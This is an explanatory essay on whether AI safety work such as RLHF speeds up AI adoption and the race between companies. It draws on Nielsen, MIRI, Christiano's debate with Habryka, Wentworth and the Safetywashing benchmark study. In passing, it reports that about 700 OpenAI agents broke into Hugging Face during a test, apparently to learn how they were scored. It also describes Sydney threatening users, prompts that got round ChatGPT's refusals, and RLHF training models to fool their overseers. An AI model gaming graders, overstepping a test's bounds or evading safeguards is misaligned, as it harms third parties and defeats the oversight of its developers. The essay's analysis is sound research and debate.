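# Does making AI safer to deploy speed up its adoption and the AI race?

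## The safety techniques in question and the main answers

Developers use some AI safety techniques to make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and keep behaving well when users try to trick them. These techniques make a model less harmful, but also easier to sell and to defend before a regulator. Researchers who agree that advanced AI could be dangerous therefore disagree about this work. Some think it mostly removes commercial obstacles and speeds up a race between AI companies towards systems that nobody can control. Others think it protects people and speeds up the race little, if at all, and some of them add that nobody will learn to make powerful systems safe without first building and releasing weaker ones.

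### How the techniques work

The best known of the techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people score highly. A language model's first and longest stage of training teaches it to predict the next word on a web page, but a likely next word is often not a helpful answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI addressed this problem in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and trained its existing model, GPT-3, to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers from best to worst.

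OpenAI used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, *r*. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the human choices. The estimated probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. In the last step, the language model answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. The method is affordable because the reward model, trained on a limited number of human judgements, replaces human raters at this stage.

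The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. On tasks where answers should rest only on a supplied text, the rate of invented material fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for respectful language, but two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. The model also got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, an effect Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". Mixing some of the original text prediction back into the training removed most of this loss. The prompts came mainly from OpenAI's own customers, so the contractors were grading both safety and customer satisfaction.

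In refusal training, developers collect requests they judge harmful and train the model to decline them while still answering harmless ones. The two are hard to tell apart, because a question about the weak points of a country's defences against biological attack may come from a student or an attacker.

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Developers use the failures to decide what to fix before release. One crowdsourced effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

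Robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when given unusual or hostile inputs. Developers usually improve it through adversarial training, in which they build attacks and train the model to withstand them. They can train only against attacks they have examples of, so attackers keep finding new ones, although the success rate of attacks was falling by early 2026.

### From better behaviour to a faster race

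The criticism of this work depends on a chain of causes. Training makes a research system behave well enough that a company is willing to release it as a product. People and firms adopt the product, which brings in revenue and investment. Rivals see the money and speed up. This last step is racing, which means developing or deploying AI faster than one otherwise would, for fear that a rival will get ahead.

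Any of these links can fail. The training may not hold, as past attacks have shown. A well-behaved model may be a worse product if it refuses too much, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the trade-off between stronger safeguards and usefulness among the open problems for policymakers. Customers may care far more about price and ability than about good behaviour. Investors may be betting on future capabilities and give little weight to current sales. Rivals may already be moving as fast as their supply of chips allows. Partial failures also compound. If each of the four links from behaviour to racing passed on half of the effect before it, about 6% of the original effect would remain.

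Even if every step in the chain holds, that doesn't settle the work's counterfactual effect, which is the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. If OpenAI would have found another way to make its chatbot behave well six months later, then RLHF brought the product forward by six months, however large the product's consequences were.

### The case that safety work accelerates

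The physicist Michael Nielsen has made the commercial argument most fully. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he called practical alignment work (work on making AI systems act as people intend) "extremely accelerationist". He wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users quickly provoked into posting abuse, newspapers would still be giving AI minor mentions on their inside pages. He likened alignment techniques to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off, which helps make an arsenal possible because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. He argued that alignment techniques attract customers, developers who need a dependable platform, investors and governments.

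Acceleration would be tolerable if the protection lasted, but Nielsen thinks it does not, because removing guardrails from a model is much easier than putting them in, and because people with a different notion of safety, or none, can use the ideas behind a safe system. He did not conclude that everyone should stop, but he described an "alignment dilemma" in which researchers make the fastest progress through concrete work on real systems, and that same work brings dangerous systems closer.

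Nielsen (2025) takes a firmer position in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that the fundamental danger from artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task, is the power it confers, whoever or whatever wields it. Such a system might find what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and easily made technology capable of ending humanity. His main example is an engineered virus. Although one company's aligned assistant will refuse to help a doomsday cult, another group's model may not. He cites an experiment in which a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. He describes alignment as "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to satisfy customers. In his view, the market does not pay for the institutions that would stop dangerous technologies from spreading, so the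 world will lack those institutions when powerful systems arrive.

In June 2025 Nielsen added a postscript that sets out the best objections he knew. Many readers had thought he opposed aligning superintelligence at all. He answered that they were confusing control of a system with safety from it, and compared alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps up to a point but makes the swimmer worse when pursued for its own sake. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and his colleague at the Astera Institute, raised a harder objection, that if one superintelligent system ends up dominating all others, everything depends on whether it is aligned. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and one that companies will always fund well. He conceded that alignment work has probably hastened the arrival of a single dominant system while also making one less likely. He favours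 work on governance and on society's defences instead, but has doubts about this too, because such work will depend more and more on AI and so will strengthen the companies that sell it.

If the market supplies alignment, as Nielsen claims, a company can always hire another alignment researcher. One who stays away then reduces the world's safety very little, as he says, but also slows the company down very little. This is hard to reconcile with his belief that many people doing alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made a catastrophe more likely. That charge fits the few who invent a technique much better than the many who apply it. Even an inventor may have a defence, since Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, maintains that the research did more good than harm. Nielsen also moves quickly from the claim that companies pay for alignment to the claim that they pay for enough of it. Customers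 reward the good behaviour they can see, but the market may do very little to ensure that a model would behave well in situations no customer has yet met.

A more abstract argument needs almost none of the commercial chain. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a philosophy paper with the subtitle *A Climb to Armageddon?*, start from a climber who is certain to fall. At four feet up she asks for chalk. Chalk will take her higher without preventing the fall, so a friend who hands it over turns a few broken bones into a death. The version for AI has four premises:

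1. A safety failure will certainly occur, where a failure might be an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one expects the outcome to be.
3. The expected level of power at the first failure is higher with safety measures than without them.
4. One should not do what one expects to make things worse.

It follows that one should not provide the safety measures. The argument appears sound, but few will accept its conclusion, so the three philosophers present it as a puzzle and ask readers which premise is false.

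Cappelen and colleagues consider three objections to their argument. An optimist denies that failure is certain, because safety may improve faster than danger grows. They answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection whereas damage needs no precision, and that even if AI strengthens defence and attack equally, chance will at some point put attack ahead. A believer in mitigation accepts that failure will come and wants to limit the harm. They say the same obstacles apply, and that some harms, such as deaths, cannot be undone. A holist objects to judging a whole history by its first accident. Suppose a terrorist will attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is plainly right, even though it makes the first successful attack a bigger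 one. In response, Cappelen and colleagues concede that if catastrophe is coming regardless, the net effect of safety measures is complicated. They add that AI that seems safe will attract funding, which may bring the catastrophe forward.

The argument depends on failure being certain, more than the climbing story suggests. If a measure postpones failure and so doubles the damage, but also halves the chance that a failure ever comes, expected damage stays the same. If it cuts that chance by more than half, expected damage falls. The argument is therefore strongest against safeguards that only delay failure, such as a patch for this month's attacks, and weakest against research that could permanently remove a cause of failure. It also takes the growth of AI's power for granted. If a company would release its next model with or without the patch, the patch doesn't add to that power.

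The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on aligning superintelligence for two decades, reaches a similar practical conclusion from a different premise. Nielsen thinks the main danger would remain even if a system were perfectly aligned, whereas MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that the main danger is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system. RLHF changes what a model does without giving it the goals its developers want, much as a trainer can teach a tiger not to eat him without making it care whether he lives. RLHF also depends on people who can judge the model's answers, and will fail once the answers are too advanced for them to judge. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in July 2023, when it set up a team to find methods that would work on superintelligence, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

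On this view, the labs' safety work and capability work both contribute to the same race. Repeated correction makes the product look obedient to the public, and having safety teams takes pressure off the companies. MIRI says industry alignment efforts often seem to serve as a "fig leaf to ward off regulation". Safety work may therefore speed up AI by persuading governments not to intervene, even if it never attracts a customer. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively, and wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The lower someone's estimate of that risk, the more weight they will give to the everyday harms that the techniques prevent, relative to the harm from a small acceleration.

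### The case that safety and usefulness advance together

InstructGPT is also the best early evidence for the other side. A model that makes things up less often and follows instructions better is both safer and more useful. InstructGPT's alignment tax, the performance lost by aligning a model, was negative for many purposes, since people preferred the aligned model. Defenders of the work consider this fortunate, because if safety made products worse, competition would push companies to skip it, and careful companies would lose the market to competitors that did.

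OpenAI built a strategy on this idea, which it calls iterative deployment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that releasing a series of weaker systems lets a company learn from their failures while the stakes are low and gives the public and legislators time to adapt, whereas a company that keeps a system in the laboratory until it is very powerful gets only one chance to release it safely. Altman wrote that safety and capabilities often have to progress together and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Nielsen agrees that the two are hard to separate but draws the opposite conclusion. Altman also listed accelerating an unsafe race among the dangers that might lead OpenAI to change its approach to deployment.

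The strategy works only if lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. MIRI denies that they do in the cases that matter most. It argues that a system with no opportunity to seize power gives no evidence of what it would do if it had one, so developers will face some problems for the first time when they can no longer correct a mistake. The evidence from RLHF shows that human feedback improved behaviour people could check, which does not settle the question.

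Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, was more worried about the race from the start. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), the company explained that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It began to deploy Claude once the gap with other public systems had narrowed. It argued that safety research needs frontier models because the most serious safety problems may appear only in systems near human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. Frontier models are expensive, so a company that builds them needs customers or investors.

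Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was meant to keep this dependence in check by committing the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing frontier AI development. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web (November 2026), in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO", reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to move faster, and the organisers soon counted more than a thousand signatures.

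This history supports the critics on one point, that a company that stays at the frontier to study it finds it hard to stop alone, and harder as rivals get closer. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic's safety techniques caused the race, since the company would have faced the same pressure with a cruder product and strong competitors. It also doesn't refute the research argument, because someone still has to study the most capable models. Whether that person must work for a company that sells them is an open question.

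### Whether to take the job

For many readers of these arguments, the question is whether to take a job at a frontier AI company. 80,000 Hours, which advises people who want to work on large global problems, revised its guidance on these companies in May 2024 after events had made it more concerned about them. Its answer was "it's complicated", because such a job can be a good or bad idea depending on the role, the company and the person. Supporters of taking safety jobs argue that a company without alignment researchers will not align its systems, and that insiders can experiment on the newest models and raise the alarm if something goes wrong. Opponents reply that junior staff see little of what the company does and have even less influence over it, and that a safety team may improve a company's reputation more than the safety of its systems.

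Both sides weigh the same quantities. A new researcher raises the chance that one company's systems turn out safe, but may also shorten the time everyone has to prepare. The job does good if the gain in safety exceeds the loss elsewhere, which is the number of months lost multiplied by the safety each month would have added. Nobody has measured any of these terms, and they surely differ between a job testing models for dangerous abilities and one making a chatbot more pleasant to use.

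Job titles do not always reveal the difference. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, an essay by a critic of 80,000 Hours, complains that the organisation's job board still lists jobs that help the labs grow commercially, such as prompt engineer and product research engineer, as "handpicked" ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. After an earlier complaint, the organisation had removed a listing for a software job on a team working on "human data", which is used in RLHF, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advertisement.

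Bengio no longer thinks people should judge the jobs case by case. In "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026), he urged safety-minded staff to leave. If many left at once, the companies could not replace them as easily as one person, and the effect on speed might be real. The companies would also build their next models with fewer of the people most likely to object.

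## Did RLHF research bring ChatGPT and the AI race forward?

RLHF began as a safety project, and five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Critics of safety research often cite this history because RLHF's developers, who hoped to prevent a catastrophe, may have helped start the AI race.

### From safety project to product

Paul Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), he explains that he expected the simplest workable way of aligning AI to involve people rating a model's actions. He also expected simple versions to fail eventually, because people cannot always judge an action's consequences. He wanted to work on remedies, but most machine learning researchers thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that it could be done. His manager,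 Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real human ratings from the start instead of simulated ones.

A first attempt to apply RLHF to language models in mid-2017 did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who also wanted to go beyond RLHF, started a larger team in 2018 and finished its first language project in 2019, while colleagues were building GPT-2. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and brought the method close to production. Ryan Lowe then led the group that applied it to OpenAI's products and created InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT.

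OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 so quietly that many employees did not notice. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some who did notice bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people used it in the first five days.

### Christiano's defence

Two months after ChatGPT's launch, Christiano argued that RLHF still mattered little to AI companies' revenue. He said developers could get nearly as far by training a model to imitate good answers, and could fix the most obvious faults with cruder methods. He expected RLHF to matter more later, but thought other people would have developed it by then anyway. He added that because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed up AI, their accidental contribution to its progress should normally be small.

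He defends the research itself on the grounds that harder alignment problems are difficult to study until the easy ones are solved. Few people will listen to a warning that RLHF will someday fail if nobody has built it. More ambitious proposals use the same techniques. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer that is too difficult to judge alone.

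A commenter objected that this defence also seems to imply that Christiano's work did no good, since others would have developed RLHF anyway. Christiano replied that in most of science, anyone's work mainly makes things happen sooner or in a different way. That is a fair answer, but it applies equally to the harm. An early start on RLHF gave safety researchers more time to work with the technique and companies more time to sell it. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on what the researchers did with that time.

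Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred in model size. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, since researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and meanwhile developed methods that work on small models. He also thought critics were wrong to focus on RLHF, because safety-minded people had probably sped up AI more by helping to train language models than by inventing RLHF.

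Christiano also argues that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, so progress would have been slower at first and then more abrupt once they noticed their mistake. Researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. Unspent money can create an overhang too, because a company that spends $1 billion on training a model may manage to spend ten times as much on the next one, whereas a company that already spends $10 billion will struggle to. Christiano would therefore rather see the first AI that transforms society arrive when training costs $10 billion. He also believes that most of the useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous kind, so a week gained near the end is worth more than a week lost early. He concluded that these effects cancel most of the benefit of holding RLHF back.

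This argument holds only if the delayed investment later arrives at close to full scale. If a slower start gave governments time to make rules, or left fewer companies in the field, the later surge would be smaller. Some recent evidence fits Christiano's view. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), Brockman said that OpenAI had trained its Astra model on more than 100,000 specialised chips and was still very short of computing power. A company in that position has little idle hardware to use for a sudden jump, though better algorithms could still produce one.

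### How many weeks?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Christiano published his defence, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by raising OpenAI's value and setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano found the $10 billion figure unreasonable until he learned how broadly Habryka was counting. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by large technology companies. He assumed that the total varies by about 50% from year to year and that new products explain half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of that amount to reach $10 billion, which he thought plausible for the most successful AI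 product so far. Christiano said he could probably accept $10 billion as a 2% to 5% increase in total investment.

If progress were proportional to spending, spending 2% to 5% more for one year would bring later systems forward by one to two and a half weeks. The gain is usually smaller, because skilled people are scarce and the best ideas get funding first. Christiano guessed that a one-year increase would bring them forward by less than a week, and a lasting increase by perhaps one or two weeks. Overall, he thought the release of ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, by one to four weeks.

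Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Much of the gap between his estimate and Christiano's comes from one assumption, that the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and would therefore speed it up three to five times as much per dollar. Multiplying Christiano's range by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which includes all of Habryka's range. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more. Besides the lost time, he worried most about the larger number of competitors. He thought AI would be harder to regulate with both Google and Microsoft committed to it, though another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller rivals.

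The total is at least as uncertain as the multiplier. One commenter thought Habryka's figure was far too high and guessed that the major technology companies would invest a combined $50 billion or so in 2023. An extra $10 billion would be 20% of that, and the same proportional calculation would give about ten weeks. But a market of that size would make it harder to believe that one chatbot had attracted $10 billion.

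These estimates are all for the release of ChatGPT, and RLHF was only one of its ingredients. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his estimate for RLHF alone is at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, which puts RLHF's share near zero.

Christiano's estimate of his own contribution is smaller still. He gave it in a footnote that he added to the post long afterwards, because readers including Habryka and Nielsen had interpreted the post so differently. He guessed that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, but not among the top ten. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.2%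 to 0.4% of four years is three to six days. He did not think bringing a public awakening like ChatGPT's forward by a week was a major harm, and thought it might even be a benefit.

A few days and 16 weeks are estimates of different things. If RLHF's role in ChatGPT brought AGI forward by four weeks, and there was a one-in-six chance that nobody else would have had an equivalent method ready without Christiano, his expected share would be less than five days. Someone could therefore accept both Christiano's footnote and much of Habryka's case against ChatGPT, provided that OpenAI could easily have replaced RLHF.

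### Could OpenAI have done it another way?

The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers human reviewers rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with the full RLHF method, including a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the difference was real but modest. A developer who used the models most days agreed, and had noticed a much bigger improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. Another user had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and, on the day ChatGPT came out, thought it was much better.

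This evidence counts against Habryka's remark that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, because both later models were built on GPT-3.5, a stronger system than GPT-3. But it supports Christiano less than he suggested, because text-davinci-002 had also learned from human ratings. A small gap between the two models suggests that reinforcement learning added little to a system that already used human feedback, but it can't show how a chatbot would have done without any human feedback.

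Average quality may also be the wrong measure. A company with a reputation to protect cares about the worst answers that hostile users can extract, and ordinary tests hardly measure those. One commenter guessed that RLHF does more to prevent bad answers than to improve good ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well they can prevent the bad ones. If so, RLHF could have had a large effect on what companies were willing to release even if it improved average quality only modestly.

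Habryka thought he had found proof of this in February 2023, when Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. He relied on a guess by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney on examples of good conversations, without RLHF. If so, the next best method had produced a commercially unviable product. Others in the thread thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, because Sydney often repeated itself and earlier models trained without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages there to steer it. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that Bing ran on a "next-generation" model that Microsoft had customised for search (Heaven, 2023, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*). Even if Gwern had guessed correctly, Sydney would be poor evidence about RLHF, because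 it differed from ChatGPT in its base model, its developer and its access to the web.

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. He said ChatGPT was no more capable than they were, but was "more aligned with what humans want to do with it". He meant that it conversed, was easy to access and tried to be helpful, so he was crediting the chat interface as well as the training. He also said that nobody at OpenAI knew why ChatGPT had spread so quickly. His colleague Liam Fedus said that adding conversations to the training data had helped a great deal. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that ChatGPT and the models sold to developers were fundamentally the same technology, though RLHF was perhaps a small difference.

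John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, gave the most direct answer to whether it could have been built without RLHF in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought a developer could have got "pretty close" without reinforcement learning, though not by training once on answers that people had written. The developer would have needed several rounds of having people edit the model's own answers and retraining it on the results, a process he compared to reinforcement learning. He also recalled that early versions would claim to have sent an email or called a taxi, and that about 30 examples were enough to correct this. That is good evidence for Christiano's view that simpler methods could fix obvious faults. Schulman's account also suggests that any successful substitute would have relied heavily on human feedback, so holding back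 the particular algorithm would have gained little time.

Christiano had named Schulman as the person who would obviously have built RLHF, or something as good, if others had not. Habryka thought that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had warned him that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. In Patel's interview, Schulman said that he moved his team to language models after seeing GPT-3. He then worked on a system that answered questions by browsing the web, and turned to chat because people who ask questions want to ask follow-up questions. It sounds as though he would have built a chatbot one way or another, although he was working at a company where RLHF was already well developed.

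OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT better supports Habryka's view. Schulman told Heaven that the team's biggest concern was that the model made things up. The team decided it could release ChatGPT if the model was more factual and safer than those already available, and limited tests suggested that it was. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the model had learned to refuse many requests just from training on human preferences. Good behaviour was therefore part of the case for release, but the standard was low, because OpenAI already considered GPT-3.5 safe enough to sell.

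Even so, OpenAI nearly didn't launch ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of more specialised products, and changed its mind after those failed to catch on inside the company. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had to pay about 200 people to test ChatGPT. The company expected GPT-4, which had finished training in about August 2022, to be its success, and released ChatGPT partly to get its servers ready for that model. RLHF had existed for years by then, so it was clearly not enough to start a race without a product the public could try for free.

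Brockman's account also helps to limit the estimates. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. Christiano had said that the gap between what language models could do and what people thought they could do would probably have closed then anyway. If he was right, ChatGPT brought the public's discovery forward by about fifteen weeks. At least half of that head start would have to last until AGI for AGI to arrive 8 to 16 weeks sooner. This could happen if those months changed the race permanently, for instance by drawing in a competitor that would otherwise have stayed out. Without a lasting change like that, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks seems more likely.

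The same limit does not apply to RLHF, because GPT-4 used it too. Schulman recalled that the first versions of GPT-4 trained to follow instructions were sometimes amazing but also unreliable, with occasional "unhinged outputs", and were clearly not ready for the public. OpenAI spent months on the model before releasing it. This is probably the best evidence that training a model to behave well can determine when a company sells it. Without any such training, both products would have come later, but it is hard to see who would have prevented it, given how much companies stood to gain.

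### Does RLHF hide problems?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects to RLHF because he thinks it hides problems, a concern that has little to do with speed. Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing that. Wentworth argues that this process fails when people can't see the problems, and that RLHF makes them harder to see because it trains a model to produce whatever looks good to the people judging it. He imagines someone asking a future model to design a cheap fusion generator. The design works and human raters would have given it full marks, but nobody thinks to ask whether a buyer could turn it into a bomb.

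Wentworth adds that nobody needs to do RLHF research for the sake of safety, even where the method works. If fixing visible faults is enough to make AI safe, companies will do it unprompted because customers complain about those faults, and if it isn't enough, RLHF won't help. A critic replied that this leaves out cases where ordinary commercial work falls just short and some early research makes up the difference. Wentworth considers such cases too rare to matter. He also puts the chance that trial and error will fail to align AGI close to 100%, and his argument is much weaker without that confidence. Like Nielsen's claim that the market supplies alignment, the argument also makes it harder to blame RLHF researchers for the race.

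Christiano does not mention Wentworth in his post, but he answers the charge that RLHF "covers up problems". He says researchers can still train models without RLHF and study those. They can also let a weak judge train a model and have a stronger judge look for what the weak one missed, which produces realistic examples of a model fooling its overseer. Christiano thinks that companies faced with visible faults would use some other superficial fix, or adopt RLHF later, rather than find deeper solutions. He seems right about companies, but the experiment with two judges works only while a stronger judge exists. Christiano had acknowledged a version of this difficulty in December 2022, when he said that using human raters to reduce the risk of an AI takeover might produce a system that fails only once it has passed human ability.

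ChatGPT's first months gave some support to each view. The model refused bad requests well in ordinary use, but Agarwal told Heaven that people could easily write prompts that got around the refusals. The training had hidden the model's ability to answer such requests without removing it. However, OpenAI had known about these prompts before the launch, and Agarwal said the product's popularity had made known problems urgent.

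A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently in most cases to find out how the test was scored. Whatever training OpenAI had given the agents had not stopped them from trying to learn what the graders were looking for. Wentworth expects high ratings to conceal this kind of fault. People discovered it only after the break-in, but they could still correct the systems responsible.

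## Does safety work protect the public or improve the product?

RLHF made OpenAI's models both safer and more useful, so critics and defenders can disagree about whether it is product development or safety research. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Thomas Woodside proposed a rule for telling the two apart. They wanted researchers to avoid capabilities externalities, advances in general AI ability that safety research causes as a side effect. Under their rule, a safety method should improve safety more than an ordinary gain in ability would, and researchers should measure both effects rather than rely on intuition.

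Hendrycks and Woodside give anomaly detection, which means noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data, as one example of good safety research. Better image classifiers tend to be better at noticing strange images, so a researcher can appear to make safety progress just by building a better classifier. But on the trend they plotted, even a perfect classifier would rate a strange image as more unusual than an ordinary one only about 88% of the time. Any further improvement has to come from work on detection itself, which usually leaves general ability unchanged.

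Learning human preferences, the basis of RLHF, is one cited example of safety work that improves the product. People prefer smarter models, so training a model to write the summaries people like best largely trains it to write better summaries.

Hendrycks and Woodside accepted that companies are more likely to deploy systems that seem safe. They thought this sped up AI very little compared with direct work on capabilities, so their rule leaves it out, but they offered no measurement. This is the effect that worries Nielsen most. A method that only taught a model to refuse dangerous requests would easily pass their rule, even if it was the only thing a company still needed to launch a product. Another critic thought the rule was too strict, because it would make researchers give up realistic approaches, including RLHF, in return for small delays.

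### Safety that pays for itself

AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, thinks researchers should look for methods that improve both safety and ability. Its essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* assumes that nobody can stop the commercial push towards more capable AI, and concludes that the best safety method is one that companies must adopt to stay competitive. Its main example is RLHF, which every leading lab uses, including some that seem to care little about alignment. The essay also cites a 2022 Anthropic finding that alignment training made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable but larger ones more capable.

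In AE Studio's survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. The researchers had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to such work. The strict form of Hendrycks and Woodside's rule is therefore unpopular in the field, though people who are paid to do alignment research have a reason to think it is harmless.

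*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* makes a similar case with a narrower definition. It counts a safety investment as a tax if it hurts a company's profits over the next 3 to 12 months, and as a windfall if it helps them. Companies choose among the taxes and windfalls they know about, so a researcher who discovers a new windfall can change what companies do without persuading them to care about safety.

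Commenters on AE Studio's essay raised two good objections. One said that RLHF combines training in helpfulness with training in harmlessness, and doubted that dropping the harmlessness training would make a model less capable. Users often complain about refusals, so harmlessness training may still make models less useful, with the gains from helpfulness training hiding the loss. Another said that alignment research can make AI more useful on average without making a safe superintelligence any easier to build than a dangerous one. AE Studio agreed and said it was recommending only techniques that do both.

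The two sides largely agree about what RLHF did but disagree about whether the extra capability matters. AE Studio assumes that companies would soon have found that capability anyway, which would mean that both the benefit and the harm were smaller, as in Christiano's defence of RLHF.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Hendrycks later helped to test how far safety and capability overlap. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined the benchmarks, or standard tests, that researchers use to measure safety. They began by giving each language model a single score for general capability:

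1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them in a table with one row per model and one column per test.
2. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more because of its units.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. This one combination accounted for about 71% of the variation between models.
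4. Each model's capabilities score was its weighted total. The scores ran from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for a large one in the examples they published.

They then ranked the models by capability and by their result on a safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings matched. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other. For comparison, two capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

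| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids common US stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
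| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids seeking power and doing harm in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, report a higher score on one of these benchmarks and describe this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They criticised Google DeepMind for presenting one such test as a safety measure, although its designers had included it only to check reading comprehension.

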